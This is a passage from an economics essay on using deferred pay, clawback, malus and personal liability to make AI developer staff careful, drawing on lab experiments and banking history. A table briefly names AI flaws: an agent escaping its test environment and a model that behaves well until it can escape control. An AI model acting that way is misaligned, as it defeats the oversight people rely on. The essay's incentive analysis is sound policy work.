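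Thanassoulis and Tanaka are more sceptical of inside debt, and the disagreement is about timing. In their model, the executive picks a project, lenders see how risky it is, and she then receives part of her pay as company debt at the market interest rate. If the debt has a one in ten chance of paying nothing, the company has to promise about $1.11 million for every $1 million lent. She expects to get $1 million whichever project she chose, so the debt doesn't make her more careful. It does so only if the company fixes what it owes her before she chooses.

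It also has to be truly at risk. *CEO Inside Debt Holdings and the Riskiness of Firm Investment and Financial* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2011) reports that several chief executives lost large parts of their inside debt (pensions and deferred pay) when their companies failed in the financial crisis. Holding inside debt didn't prevent those failures, though this doesn't show what the executives would have done without it.

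Two further problems matter more for AI than for banks. Edmans says shareholders should want inside debt because worried lenders charge higher interest. But the people an AI model might injure don't lend the company money, so they can't charge it more for being reckless, and shareholders have little reason to protect them unless a law requires it. Inside debt also loses its effect as the harm grows. If the harm in the example rose from $9 trillion to $90 trillion, the executive's $100 million claim would fall from $1 million to $100,000, a drop she would hardly notice.

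### One engineer among thousands

A chief executive can change a company's overall risk by moving a release date, but most of the people who build a model can't. The economist Bengt Holmström analyzed their situation in "Moral Hazard in Teams" (1982). When people produce something together and nobody can tell who contributed what, each bears the full burden of her own effort but receives only a share of what it produces. Holmström proved that no way of dividing the whole product among the team gives everyone enough reason to work.

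Suppose an AI developer has 4,000 employees, who would each lose $1 million of deferred pay after a near miss. A week of extra checks would cost one engineer $5,000 in effort and cut the chance of a near miss by 0.01 percentage points. The checks are worth $400,000 to the staff as a whole but only $100 to her, so she skips them.

Holmström's solution was a group penalty, in which everyone loses a lot if the result falls short and an outsider keeps the money. In theory, each member then behaves as if the whole result depended on her. That works well when the team can guarantee success by doing its job. In a company of thousands, where a near miss may happen however hard any one person works, the engineer's $100 doesn't change. If the employer is the outsider and keeps the cancelled shares, it also profits from declaring a near miss, so it could give them to victims or a charity instead.

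Collective forfeiture might still work through mutual monitoring. A colleague who reviews the engineer's code may spot a missing check in two minutes, and insisting on it takes little effort. But the colleague also gains only $100 from speaking up, so the incentive to monitor is as weak as the incentive to do the work. Monitoring should work better in small groups. If ten people run containment and each would lose $2 million if it failed, a check that cuts the risk by one percentage point is worth $20,000 to each of them. They also work closely enough to notice who skipped it. But the shared penalty would also give all ten a reason to keep quiet about a failure.

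Banks can often trace a loss to an employee, such as the loan officer who made a bad loan. *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay*, by Inderst, Hoffmann and Opp, studies an employee who divides her effort between winning business and checking its quality, and whose poor checking later leads to loan defaults or lost customers. Tracing a loss is harder at an AI company, because a dangerous tendency in a model may come from training data, a reward signal and a hurried evaluation, each the work of a different team.

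It therefore makes more sense to penalize ordinary staff for their conduct than for results. An employer can often prove that an engineer switched off a monitor or marked a test as passed without running it, even if it could never prove that she caused an escape. Penalties for results suit the few people who set deadlines, staffing and release dates, because their choices have a large enough effect on the risk.

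### Who would still take the job

Even a well-aimed penalty can change who takes the job. Suppose a developer offers two candidates $10 million in deferred pay, forfeited after a near miss, and a rival offers each of them $9 million with no conditions. The first candidate puts the chance of a near miss at 20 percent, so she values the package at $8 million before discounting. The second puts it at 2 percent and values the package at $9.8 million. The worried candidate goes to the rival and the confident one joins the developer, though both might have done the job equally well.

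The penalty can also attract the right person. Suppose the two candidates agree about the danger but one is more careful, so her chance of a near miss is 5 percent and the other's is 20 percent. The same package is then worth $9.5 million to the more careful candidate and $8 million to the less careful one.

Which effect is stronger depends on whether candidates differ more in how they behave or in what they believe. For catastrophes, I expect beliefs to matter more, since well-informed people's estimates of the danger from AI differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

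Near misses are common enough for people's estimates to converge, so a near-miss penalty should favour the overconfident less. A penalty for conduct should favour them least, because a careful person can avoid it no matter how dangerous she thinks the technology is.

Penalties attached to a post give people a reason to turn it down if they expect trouble they can't prevent. Under US rules for winding up a giant failed financial company, senior executives can lose two years' pay. An executive can keep the money by proving that she acted with care, but not by proving that her actions had nothing to do with the failure.

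Deferral alone also deters people who worry about an AI catastrophe. Someone who discounts at 15 percent a year and sees a 10 percent chance each year that a catastrophe makes her savings worthless values a dollar due in eight years at about 14 cents. A colleague with the same discount rate who puts the yearly chance at 1 percent values it at about 30 cents. If an employer pays mostly in stock deferred that long, its most worried staff therefore value their pay at about half what its least worried staff do.

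When an employee leaves, her new employer can undo a penalty by replacing the deferred pay she forfeits. Thanassoulis and Tanaka note that malus and clawback can still apply after an employee moves if her new contract lets the old employer's findings count against her. Rival AI developers have little reason to write such contracts unless a regulator requires it.

### How long a flaw takes to surface

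The right delay after a model release depends on the kind of flaw. The times below are rough guesses. The last column assumes a common arrangement in which an award granted on the day of release vests in equal quarterly installments over four years.

| Flaw | Time until evidence appears | Share of the award still unvested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent can escape its test environment | Days to months | More than 90 percent if found within three months |
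| The model helps criminals break into computer systems | Months to two years | 50 percent or more |
| The model helps someone develop a biological weapon | One to five years | 75 percent at best, possibly none |
| The model behaves well only until it has a real chance to escape control | Unknown, perhaps not before a catastrophe | Possibly none |

Ordinary vesting thus lasts long enough to cover the flaws that surface fastest, if the contract lets the employer cancel shares over them. Even those flaws can stay hidden if nobody looks, as did the incidents that Anthropic found in its old logs months after they happened.

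The table overstates how long vesting keeps pay at risk after a release, because companies rarely make awards on release day. If an executive's four-year award is already two years old when she approves a model, half of it is still at stake, and two years later none is. While she stays, newer awards replace the old ones, and a broad malus clause could cover those. If she resigns a year after approving a risky release, she is exposed only if some of her pay is still deferred or the company can claw back what it has already paid her.

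Waiting longer isn't always useful, because AI models have shorter lives than bank loans. A developer may replace a model within a year or two and shut the old one down. By then, most flaws that use would expose will have surfaced, and further years without an incident reveal little about whether the release was careful. Hoffmann and colleagues find that in a similar pattern, even a small extra delay can reduce care, unless the manager has strong offers elsewhere. But a flaw in the training method could surface years later, because the developer may carry it over into the next model.

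No practical delay would reveal a flaw in a model that stays hidden until the catastrophe. But an outside auditor could establish within weeks of a release whether the executive ran the required tests and what she did about the results, so a penalty for skipping the tests needs only a short deferral.

For flaws that do emerge through use, an employer could hold back part of an executive's pay until two years after it retires the model, instead of until a fixed date. That wouldn't work for a model whose weights the employer has published, because anyone can keep running it. The employer would have to choose a cut-off date, and harm that surfaced later wouldn't reduce the executive's deferred pay.

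## Laboratory tests of clawback, deferral and rare penalties

Deferred pay makes an executive careful only if she thinks about the money when she decides. The calculations so far have assumed that she multiplies each possible loss by its probability, but people often don't. Experimenters can test how pay rules affect risk-taking by assigning the rules to volunteers at random, so that if one group takes more risk, the difference is probably due to its pay rule.

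### A cap and a malus clause at an imaginary bank

Harris, Mercieca and colleagues (2018), in *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice*, a Bank of England staff working paper, tested two of the rules that regulators imposed on bankers. Their 173 volunteers came mainly from a university laboratory's pool and from master's courses. Each first invested an imaginary £100,000 inheritance in one of six assets, which ranged from a safe one with a low return to a long shot with a high one. Each then invested £100 million for an imaginary bank, this time for a real cash bonus under one of three schemes:

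- The proportional scheme paid £1 for every £1 million of profit and charged nothing for a loss.
- The capped scheme paid the same, up to £4.
- The malus scheme paid the proportional bonus only if the asset also avoided a loss in an imaginary second year.

One asset on the list had an 85 percent chance of earning £2 million. The table compares the average bonus from this asset with that from a made-up long shot, which has a 40 percent chance of earning £5 million.

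| Scheme | 85 percent chance of £2 million | 40 percent chance of £5 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional | £1.70 | £2.00 |
| Capped | £1.70 | £1.60 |
| Malus | £1.45 | £0.80 |

The volunteers behaved roughly as expected from these figures. People on the proportional scheme took more risk for the bank than they had with the inheritance, and they chose high-risk assets more often than people on the other two schemes.

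The experimenters then paid a bonus only if the profit reached a target of £5 million. In the table, the safer asset would now pay nothing under any scheme, so even someone facing malus would do better with the riskier one. *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2019) reports that all three groups moved towards high-risk assets and that their choices no longer differed by a statistically significant amount. On a risk scale from 0 to about 27.6, the average choice rose by 8.5 points. With fewer than 60 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest remaining effect of malus. Still, an AI developer that adds a malus clause to a bonus for topping a benchmark probably shouldn't expect the clause to reduce risk-taking much.

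The volunteers could also work for better options. Each five-digit sum they solved by hand revealed another asset, up to 24 in all. *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choices*, a poster by Harris, Mercieca and colleagues on the same experiment, gives the number of sums people tried.

| Scheme | Mean | Median | Tried none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional | 11.5 | 9 | 8.8 percent |
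| Capped | 8.8 | 6 | 19.3 percent |
| Malus | 10.3 | 9 | 6.8 percent |

A cap reduces the reward for a great discovery, so people have less reason to look for one. The evidence for this is weak, because the gap in the last column is between 11 of 57 people on the capped scheme and 5 of 57 on the proportional one. Malus leaves the top reward in place, and the experimenters found no significant fall in effort under it.

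The volunteers took home £19.46 on average, including £10 for turning up, for a session of about an hour. Nobody outside the laboratory could get hurt, and the volunteers couldn't hire lawyers to fight for a lost bonus. An experiment like this can show which of two schemes makes people more cautious, but not how cautious an executive with $50 million at stake would be. The lack of victims could bias the results in either direction. A real executive might hold back from a dangerous release because she doesn't want to kill anyone, whatever her contract says, or she might take risks with strangers' lives that she wouldn't take with her own money.

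### Pay for beating others

In a 2020 follow-up, Harris, Tanaka and Soane studied bonuses that depend on outperforming colleagues. The 253 participants were university students, according to a news report by Huw Jones. The cap and malus both reduced risk-taking when the bonus depended only on a person's own results. People took more risk under every scheme when the bonus depended on beating peers, and the cap and malus had much weaker effects.

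The cap in this experiment was also stricter than the legal one. It limited total pay, while the legal cap limited only the ratio of bonus to salary, so a bank could comply by raising salaries (Harris, Sakalauskaite and Tanaka, 2023, *Does the bonus cap work?*).

In *Peer information and risk taking under competitive and non competitive pay schemes*, Brown, Ryvkin and Brookins (2017) found that people took less risk under competitive pay when they knew nothing about their peers, and more when they could see what their peers had done or earned. AI developers can see what their peers have done, because they publish their models' test scores and announce their releases.

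In the 2020 experiment, people took less risk when they could earn a bonus only if their team avoided a loss. This offers some support for collective penalties, at least in groups much smaller than a developer's whole staff.

### Penalties that make people bolder

In *An experimental study of the effects of negative, capped and deferred bonuses*, Hartmann and Slapničar (2014) gave 153 students a two-period investment task. The students took more risk under a scheme that could produce a negative bonus, whereas a regulator would hope for less. That scheme also had a wider spread of possible bonuses, so the attraction of a larger reward may explain the result better than the penalty does.

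*The Impact of Clawback Provisions on Information Processing and Investment Behaviour* (Hirsch, Reichert and Sohn, 2017) compared contracts that made managers pay for losses with contracts that offered only a bonus. Clawback made people more cautious when a decision could lead to either a gain or a loss for the company, but it made them take more risk when the company was certain to lose and the decision affected only how much. They justified that risk to themselves by giving too much weight to reasons why the project might succeed.

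This fits prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. People feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and will often gamble to avoid a sure loss.

An AI executive could face such a choice if a model had already done serious damage and her employer would claw back pay in proportion to the final bill. Shutting the model down now would cost her $10 million for certain. Leaving it running while engineers try a repair would have an even chance of costing her nothing or $22 million. The gamble is worse by $1 million on average, but she may well take it. If her contract offered only a bonus, and the accident had already wiped that out, the gamble could not save her any money.

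Ertel (2021), in *The Effects of Clawback Provisions on Investment Behaviour*, explains that the effect occurs only if the clawback can reach fixed pay as well as bonuses and grows with the company's loss. In his own two online experiments, with 205 participants, clawback changed investment choices only when the clause made a large enough difference to the decision. A developer could weaken the temptation by letting an executive keep more of her pay if she shuts a failing model down promptly.

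Few researchers have studied clawback with experiments. Ertel searched well-regarded journals and found 24 articles on it, four of which used experiments. Most of the others examined company data under American accounting rules.

### Getting around the clause

People can also respond to a penalty by switching to something it doesn't cover. The American Accounting Association's *How Board Monitoring and Mandated Clawbacks Shape Managers' Use of Discretion* summarizes an experiment in which 127 MBA students played chief executives who wanted to reach a short-term profit goal. They could adjust the accounts, for example by setting aside less for warranty claims, or cut spending on things such as advertising. When the board was weak, a compulsory clawback pushed them towards cutting spending, which a correction of the accounts would not expose. The clawback had no such effect when the board monitored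 them closely.

Similarly, an AI executive who would lose pay for releasing a model that failed a safety test might respond by ordering an easier test. An outside auditor who checks the choice of tests would play roughly the same role as the strong board in the experiment.

People can also avoid a penalty by lying. In an experiment by Jennifer Nichol, described in CPA Practice Advisor, 99 business students answered 30 hard questions and reported their own scores. A reported score of 25 or more earned $15, and a lower one earned $10. Nichol told half of the students that the extra $5 was a bonus, and the other half that they would lose $5 as a penalty if they fell short. The students who faced a penalty lied more, even though the payments were the same.

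Malus also takes away something people already think of as theirs, so this result adds to the worry that executives would hide near misses. But Nichol's students lied over $5 and had no careers to lose if they were caught.

### Deferral without a threat

Having to wait for a bonus might change how people think even if nobody can cancel the bonus. Cheng, Dinh and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *The Effect of Bonus Deferral on Managers' Investment Decisions*. In an earlier version, *The effect of bonus deferral on managers’ self-interest*, participants read about a manager who could make an investment that would help the company in the long run but reduce the manager's own bonus. Participants were more willing to invest if the bonus would arrive later. The proposed explanation is that distant money feels more abstract, so the company's future and the manager's own reputation matter more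 by comparison, but this held up only for managers who expected to leave their job soon.

That is encouraging for deferral, since AI staff change jobs often. But the participants answered questions about a scenario, and the choice they favoured served the company's long-term interests. They might not have favoured a choice that protected the public at the company's expense.

Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, got a less encouraging result from an experiment with commercial bank loan officers in India. Strong performance pay made the officers screen loan applications more carefully and lend more profitably, but deferring the pay weakened the effect. This result is compatible with the more encouraging one if deferral weakens all of a bonus's effects, including the useful ones. Deferral would then make a bonus for shipping quickly less dangerous, but it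 would also make a bonus for careful testing less useful.

### Losses people seldom see

All these volunteers knew roughly what they could lose. *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev, 2004) examines how people treat rare events when nobody tells them the odds. In one problem, people chose between losing 3 units for certain and taking a 10 percent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. One group read a description of the odds. The other group pressed two buttons as often as they liked, saw one sample outcome each time, and then made a single choice that counted.

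Thirty-six percent of the people who read the odds took the gamble, compared with 72 percent of those who learned by pressing the buttons. The readers gave the rare loss more weight than its probability justified, and the button-pressers gave it less.

Part of the reason is that people typically pressed the buttons only about 15 times in all, or seven or eight times per button. Someone who samples a 10 percent risk seven times has a 48 percent chance of never seeing the loss. In 2018, Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig pooled many later experiments and found a smaller gap, of about ten percentage points on average.

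An AI executive is partly in each position. She has read estimates of the chance of catastrophe, which might lead her to overweight that chance. But laboratory participants who read the odds all saw the same ones and had no reason to doubt them, whereas she can choose among widely differing estimates. She also has experience of releasing models, none of which has caused a trillion-dollar disaster.

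As people repeat a choice, their own experience probably comes to influence them more than the odds they were told. In *Effects of feedback and complexity on repeated decisions from description*, Tomás Lejarraga and Cleotilde Gonzalez (2011) gave people the odds and then showed them the result of each choice. These people ended up choosing much like people who had never been told the odds. An executive who took the warnings seriously before her first release may therefore take them less seriously after her tenth, even if the risk has grown with each model. A near miss can correct this, but only if she hears about it. If the chance of one is 10 percent a year, there is a 59 percent chance that she will see none in five years.

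### A likelier penalty or a harsher one

The same difference may explain why experiments on punishment have produced conflicting results. A 1 percent yearly chance of losing $100 million and a 20 percent yearly chance of losing $5 million both cost an executive an average of $1 million a year. In theory, if she dislikes risk, the larger, rarer penalty should deter her more.

Lana Friesen found support for this in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (2012). Her participants knew the chance of an inspection and the size of the fine when they decided whether to obey a rule. Raising the fine improved compliance more than an equivalent rise in the chance of inspection.

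Kinneret Teodorescu and colleagues (2021) found the opposite in *Frequency of enforcement is more important than the severity of punishment in reducing violation behaviors*. Frequent small fines reduced violations more than rare large ones with the same expected cost. Their participants faced the same temptation repeatedly and learned from experience.

Results also depend on who takes part. Michael Block and Vernon Gerety (1995) found that students responded more to the size of a penalty and prisoners more to its likelihood, but nobody has run the same comparison on technology executives.

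The repeated experiment is closer to the situation of someone who approves releases year after year. About nine in ten executives facing a 1 percent yearly chance of a penalty would go ten years without one, and by then many would probably have stopped thinking about it. With a 20 percent yearly chance, only about one in nine would go that long without a penalty. A huge but rare clawback might impress an executive when she signs her contract, but a smaller, more frequent penalty is more likely to be on her mind when she sets a release date.

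Even a frequent penalty could lose its effect outside the laboratory, because it would come long after the choice instead of within seconds. An executive might lose deferred pay three years after a bad release, following an inquiry her lawyers contested throughout. By then she may have approved a dozen more models and been paid for all of them.

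## What banking data show about personal exposure and risk

Bank records cover penalties that wiped out personal fortunes years after a decision, which laboratory experiments cannot reproduce. But these penalties were not assigned at random, and banks whose managers stood to lose more usually differed from other banks in several ways. The most useful studies therefore look for differences in managers' exposure that had little to do with how much risk a bank wanted to take.

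### Marriage dates in New England

In nineteenth-century New England, how much a banker stood to lose could depend on when he married. Under traditional law, a bride's cash and securities became her husband's, so his creditors could take them. From the 1840s, states passed laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married afterwards.

This mattered greatly to bankers because shareholders of national banks had double liability. If the bank failed, they lost their shares and could also owe up to the shares' par (face) value. Suppose a banker held shares with a par value of $10,000, owned $4,000 of other property, and had a wife who brought $20,000 in securities to the marriage. If his bank failed, he would have to pay the full $10,000 if he had married before the law changed, but his creditors could get only his $4,000 if he had married afterwards.

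In *For Richer, for Poorer*, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) compared banks from 1867 to 1880 by whether their managers had married before or after a law that reduced their personal liability. Banks whose managers had married after the law borrowed more relative to their capital, admitted losses later, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The researchers found no evidence that the lower liability increased investment.

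Men who married later were usually younger, and younger bankers might take more risk anyway. But the effects were largest for the bankers whose liability fell the most, which youth alone wouldn't explain. A bank that wanted to take more risk could still have preferred managers with protected households. Even so, this is probably the best evidence that personal liability changes how managers behave, because it concerns the people who approved the loans and most of them had married long before the depression.

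### Double liability and its critics

Most American banks had double liability before the 1930s, but some states gave the banks they chartered ordinary limited liability. *The impact of contingent liability on commercial bank risk taking* (Esty, 1998) used data from 1900 to 1915 on 84 publicly traded banks in California, Illinois and Missouri. Banks with stricter liability held a smaller proportion of risky assets, and their value fluctuated less. They were also less likely to buy more risky assets when their net worth fell. The extra liability seems to have weakened the usual temptation to take more risk when a company is failing.

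*Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (Grossman, 2001) also found that double liability reduced risk-taking but didn't guarantee stability in a widespread crisis. In state-level data from 1892 to 1930, states with limited liability had more bank failures in normal times and fewer during crises. One possible reason for the crisis result is that a crisis hits some regions much harder than others, so differences between state averages may mostly reflect which states were hit hardest.

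British banks had a wider range of liability rules, and some had unlimited liability. One of these, the City of Glasgow Bank, collapsed in 1878 after its directors had concealed bad loans for years. The liquidators demanded £2,750 for every £100 of stock, and only 254 of the 1,819 shareholders remained solvent. A court sent the bank's manager and six directors to prison. Unlimited liability got depositors all their money back, but it hadn't prevented the failure, since most of the shareholders who had to pay could not see what the directors were doing. Still, *Contingent Capital and Bank Risk-Taking among British Banks before World War I* found that banks whose shareholders would owe more in a failure appear to have taken less risk between 1878 and 1912.

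Later research has not supported critics' fear that double liability might replace richer and more careful bank shareholders with people of little wealth, who had less to lose from a demand for more money. Martin Van Buren, as governor of New York, had warned of shareholders of "low character".

### The Great Depression as a test

Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021), in *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, collected records on about 4,200 state-chartered banks. They paired states that had limited liability with neighbours in the same Federal Reserve district that had double liability, such as Connecticut with Massachusetts and Alabama with Georgia, and compared only banks of similar size. The table gives approximate rates for the period from 1929 to February 1933.

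| What happened to the bank | Double liability | Limited liability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed for good | 15.5 percent | 18.6 percent |
| Taken over by another bank | 8.6 percent | 14.4 percent |
| Closed temporarily | 3.3 percent | 2.4 percent |
| Issued shares to replace lost capital | 2.1 percent | 2.8 percent |
| Any of these | 29 percent | 37 percent |

The difference in the last row is 8.4 percentage points. If liability had no effect, a gap that large would appear by chance about 3 percent of the time. The researchers then used national banks, which had double liability everywhere, to remove the effect of local shocks. The estimated gap grew, but so did the uncertainty, and the corresponding chance rose to about 10 percent.

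Shareholders under double liability made the extra payment only after a bank had failed, so the lower failure rate must have come from how people behaved beforehand, not from the banks having more money. That makes the study unusually relevant to personal exposure. Although it is about shareholders, managers and directors typically held large stakes in their banks at the time, so double liability put much more of their own money at risk.

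In 1928, before the crash, the banks with limited liability held about as much cash and borrowed about as much as the others. Aldunate and colleagues suspect that they had made riskier loans, which their balance sheets did not reveal, or took more risks after their first losses. Records on the banks that closed for good support the bad-loan explanation, because depositor runs contributed only about 30 percent as much to those closures as overdue loans did.

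Haelim Anderson, Daniel Barth and Dong Beom Choi reached a more sceptical conclusion from New York and New Jersey. National banks and state-chartered banks in the Federal Reserve followed much the same rules, but in New Jersey only the national banks had double liability. In their summary for Liberty Street Economics, *“Skin in the Game,” Depositor Discipline, and Bank Risk Taking* (2018), they report that the two groups held similar amounts of cash and capital from 1926 to 1929. During the crisis, New Jersey's double-liability banks lost about 1.5 percent of their deposits every six months, while its limited-liability banks lost 3.7 percent. There was no such gap in New York, where both groups had double liability.

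Their explanation is that double liability also protected depositors, who then had less reason to watch the bank and to withdraw their money at the first bad news. In Anderson, Barth and Choi, in *Does Increased Shareholder Liability Always Reduce Bank Moral Hazard?*|

, the full paper, they add that banks with limited liability paid higher interest, presumably because depositors wanted compensation for the greater danger.

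The two teams mostly agree on the facts. Aldunate and colleagues also found that limited-liability banks lost more deposits, but they see this as a sign that those banks were in worse health. They point out that deposit figures exist only for banks that survived, and that a hidden risk wouldn't show up in cash and capital ratios. Their argument seems stronger because they counted failures directly and covered twelve states instead of two.

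The sceptics' mechanism would also matter less for AI. People whom a model might injure have no deposits to withdraw, so promising them compensation doesn't remove a check on the developer. Regulators or insurers could still have a similar effect if they scrutinised developers less because executives had more to lose.

The old rules also made it harder for shareholders to escape liability by selling their shares. Anyone who sold after a bank got into trouble remained liable, and some states held sellers liable for up to a year if the buyer couldn't pay, even if the bank had not yet failed when they sold. AI founders who sell their stock today face no such rule.

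Double liability disappeared after 1933, mostly for political reasons. Thousands of shareholders who had no part in running their banks had to pay when they were already short of money, and federal deposit insurance offered savers another form of protection. *The Demise of Double Liability as an Optimal Contract for Large-Bank Stockholders* argues that efficient contract theory can explain both why the rule lasted so long and why it ended. A rule that applied only to the people who make the decisions would cause less resentment.

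### Bank chiefs in 2008

Modern bank executives have limited liability but often own a lot of stock. "Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis" (2011), by Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz, examines whether owning stock made them more careful. It compares chief executives' holdings in 2006 at nearly 100 large American banks with the banks' performance from July 2007 to the end of 2008. Banks whose chief executives had incentives closer to those of shareholders did no better, and by some measures did worse.

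Bank chief executives lost an average of about $30 million on their shares in the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, their shares and options had been worth more than eight times their yearly pay on average. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign that they had sold ahead of it, as they presumably would have done if they had known that their banks were likely to collapse.

In "The Wages of Failure" (2010), Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann objected to the popular version of this argument. Newspapers had described the heads of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008, as having lost their fortunes with their firms. James Cayne of Bear Stearns sold a stake once worth about $1 billion for $61 million. Bebchuk and his colleagues added up the money the top five executives at each bank had taken out since 2000.

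| Top five executives together | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of their shares at the start of 2000 | About $800 million | About $600 million |
| Cash bonuses, 2000 to 2008 | More than $300 million | More than $150 million |
| Money from selling shares, 2000 to 2008 | About $1.1 billion | About $850 million |

Both groups took out much more than their shares were worth in 2000, so they made money over the whole period even though their remaining shares became nearly worthless.

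The two sides partly measure different things. Fahlenbrach and Stulz look at what executives still had at stake when the crisis came, while Bebchuk and colleagues look at what the whole strategy had paid them. Suppose a risky strategy lets an executive take out an extra $50 million a year, with a 5 percent yearly chance of wiping out her remaining $500 million. The strategy is a good bet for her because her expected loss is only $25 million a year. Over eight years, she still has about a one in three chance of losing the $500 million. If she does, an observer can learn very little from the size of her loss about whether her pay encouraged the gamble.

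Bebchuk and colleagues did not claim to have proved that pay caused the two collapses. Their figures show only that large losses in 2008 don't rule it out. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that chief executives held on to their shares, which could also mean that they were too optimistic. If so, a larger stake would not have helped much.

Anthropic's founders have not yet sold enough shares to be in the position of the Bear Stearns executives, but they could move towards it quickly once their lock-up ends.

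### Why more shares and more liability act differently

The historical studies found that greater liability made bankers more careful, but the 2008 study found that larger shareholdings did not. The most likely explanation is that shares add to a manager's gains as well as her losses, while liability adds only to her losses.

Suppose a bank has $10 million of shareholders' money and $90 million of deposits. It can make a loan with an 80 percent chance of earning $4 million and a 20 percent chance of losing $40 million. Shareholders and depositors together would lose $4.8 million on average. The table shows the manager's average result if the bank makes the loan, assuming the bank's shares have a total par value of $10 million.

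| The manager's stake | Limited liability | Double liability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percent of the shares | Gains $12,000 | Loses $8,000 |
| 10 percent of the shares | Gains $120,000 | Loses $80,000 |

Giving her ten times as many shares makes the bad loan ten times as attractive, while double liability makes the same loan a loss for her, whatever the size of her stake. A larger stake does give her more reason to avoid mistakes that hurt shareholders too, such as lending to a fraudster, but it doesn't discourage risks that benefit shareholders at someone else's expense.

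Aldunate and colleagues cite several studies in which bankers whose incentives matched those of shareholders took excessive risks, hid losses or issued less new equity. They conclude that deferral and clawback should work because they expose bankers to further losses. Whether these tools do so depends on the form of the pay. If the manager with 10 percent of the shares also has $1 million in deferred cash that she forfeits when the bank fails, the bad loan costs her $80,000 on average, the same as under double liability. If her employer defers another $1 million in shares instead, her expected gain from the loan doubles to $240,000.

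AI developers pay mostly in stock, so making staff wait longer for it would be more like giving them a larger stake than like imposing double liability. A malus clause that cancels the stock after a failed safety test or an escaped model would be different, because employees could then lose their shares even while the company is doing well.

Doubling the liability would also do little to deter managers from risking an unlikely catastrophe. The manager considering the rushed release would see her expected loss rise from $100,000 to $200,000, still far below her expected gain of $1.98 million. She would have to owe $188 million on top of her shares, almost 19 times her stake, before the release became a bad bet for her. Double liability could influence bankers partly because failure was fairly likely. About a third of state-chartered banks failed or came close to failing in four years.

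### Clawback and deferral in company data

Studies of modern pay rules examine smaller penalties. Ilona Babenko and colleagues found in "Clawback Provisions and Firm Risk" (2023) that companies became less risky after they adopted clawback provisions, as managers invested and borrowed more conservatively. Companies chose whether to adopt these provisions, however, so the drop in risk might have come from a board's earlier decision to become more cautious, with the clawback adopted as part of that change.

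A less risky company is also not necessarily safer for the public. These studies usually measure risk by how much a company's share price or profits vary. An AI developer could reduce that variation by holding more cash and still release a model without testing it properly.

In a 2015 study in *The Accounting Review*, Lilian Chan and colleagues found that managers worked around clawback clauses. After companies voluntarily adopted clauses that applied to accounting restatements, their managers relied less on accounting estimates to improve reported profits. They turned instead to measures such as cutting research spending, which raise this year's profit at the expense of later years' and don't lead to a restatement. Total manipulation did not fall. Profits and share prices rose for a while, but the improvement reversed after three years.

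This matches the experiment in which MBA students facing a clawback cut advertising, but here the managers and companies were real. Managers at an AI developer could similarly meet every condition in a malus clause while cutting back on safety research that the clause doesn't mention. Such a cut would be hard to punish later, because nobody could say which danger the missing research would have found.

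Deferral is harder to study separately, because regulators usually introduced it together with other rules. In "Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk" (2021), Anya Kleymenova and İrem Tuna found that after the UK introduced pay rules for banks, its banks contributed less to risk in the financial system as a whole, but more of their chief executives left voluntarily. Regulators were also raising capital requirements and supervising banks more closely after the crisis, so the drop in risk can't be attributed to the pay rules alone.

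Stefano Colonnello, Michael Koetter and Konstantin Wagner found that banks offset the EU's cap on bonuses by raising fixed pay, and they found no fall in risk-taking. The cap did not change what bonuses depended on, so this result provides little evidence about malus. But it suggests that employers will try to protect their executives from a pay rule, and that a regulator has to watch total pay.

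### Bonuses at polluting water companies

A British rule for water companies is closer to what AI would need, because it penalizes executives for harm to outsiders. The Water (Special Measures) Act 2025 required Ofwat, the regulator for England and Wales, to ban performance-related pay for senior executives at companies that break certain standards. Serious pollution, a criminal conviction, weak finances or poor treatment of customers can trigger the ban. It took effect in June 2025 and immediately applied to six companies, including Thames Water, Yorkshire Water and Southern Water.

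The rule applies without proof that an executive caused the pollution, and whether or not the company's owners object. The penalty for each person is also small. An executive loses one year's bonus, no matter how many rivers the company pollutes that year.

Some executives received more money in other ways. The total pay of Southern Water's chief executive, Lawrence Gosden, nearly doubled to about £1.4 million in the first year the ban covered. Yorkshire Water's chief executive, Nicola Shaw, received £1.3 million over two years from the company's parent, Kelda Holdings, on top of her Yorkshire Water pay. The company said this was for work she did for the parent, and the payments began before the ban, so they weren't simply a replacement for lost bonuses. Thames Water paid 21 managers about £2.5 million in retention payments shortly before the ban began, then paused the rest after public criticism.

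These cases show how companies could get around a similar rule for AI. If the law banned only bonuses, a developer could raise salaries, call a payment a retention award or have its parent company pay. The cases don't establish that the ban raised pay across the industry, and they came too early to show whether it reduced pollution. Ofwat applied the ban to the financial year that had begun in April 2024, so the first executives to lose a bonus had already made that year's decisions.

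### From failed banks to injured strangers

A bank's failure hurts its depositors and shareholders at the same time, which makes it easier to deter than most AI disasters. The banks that Aldunate and colleagues studied had about 82 cents of debt for every dollar of assets. Even if all the assets became worthless, creditors would have lost less than five times as much as the shareholders, whereas the victims in the earlier AI example lost 49 times as much.

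Anthropic's high value narrows that gap, since $50 billion is about 3 percent of the company's worth. The banking results probably apply best to harms that a developer could pay for. For the largest companies, those harms now include accidents far above the SB 53 threshold. The results are much less useful for assessing a trillion-dollar catastrophe, or a small developer that could cause one.

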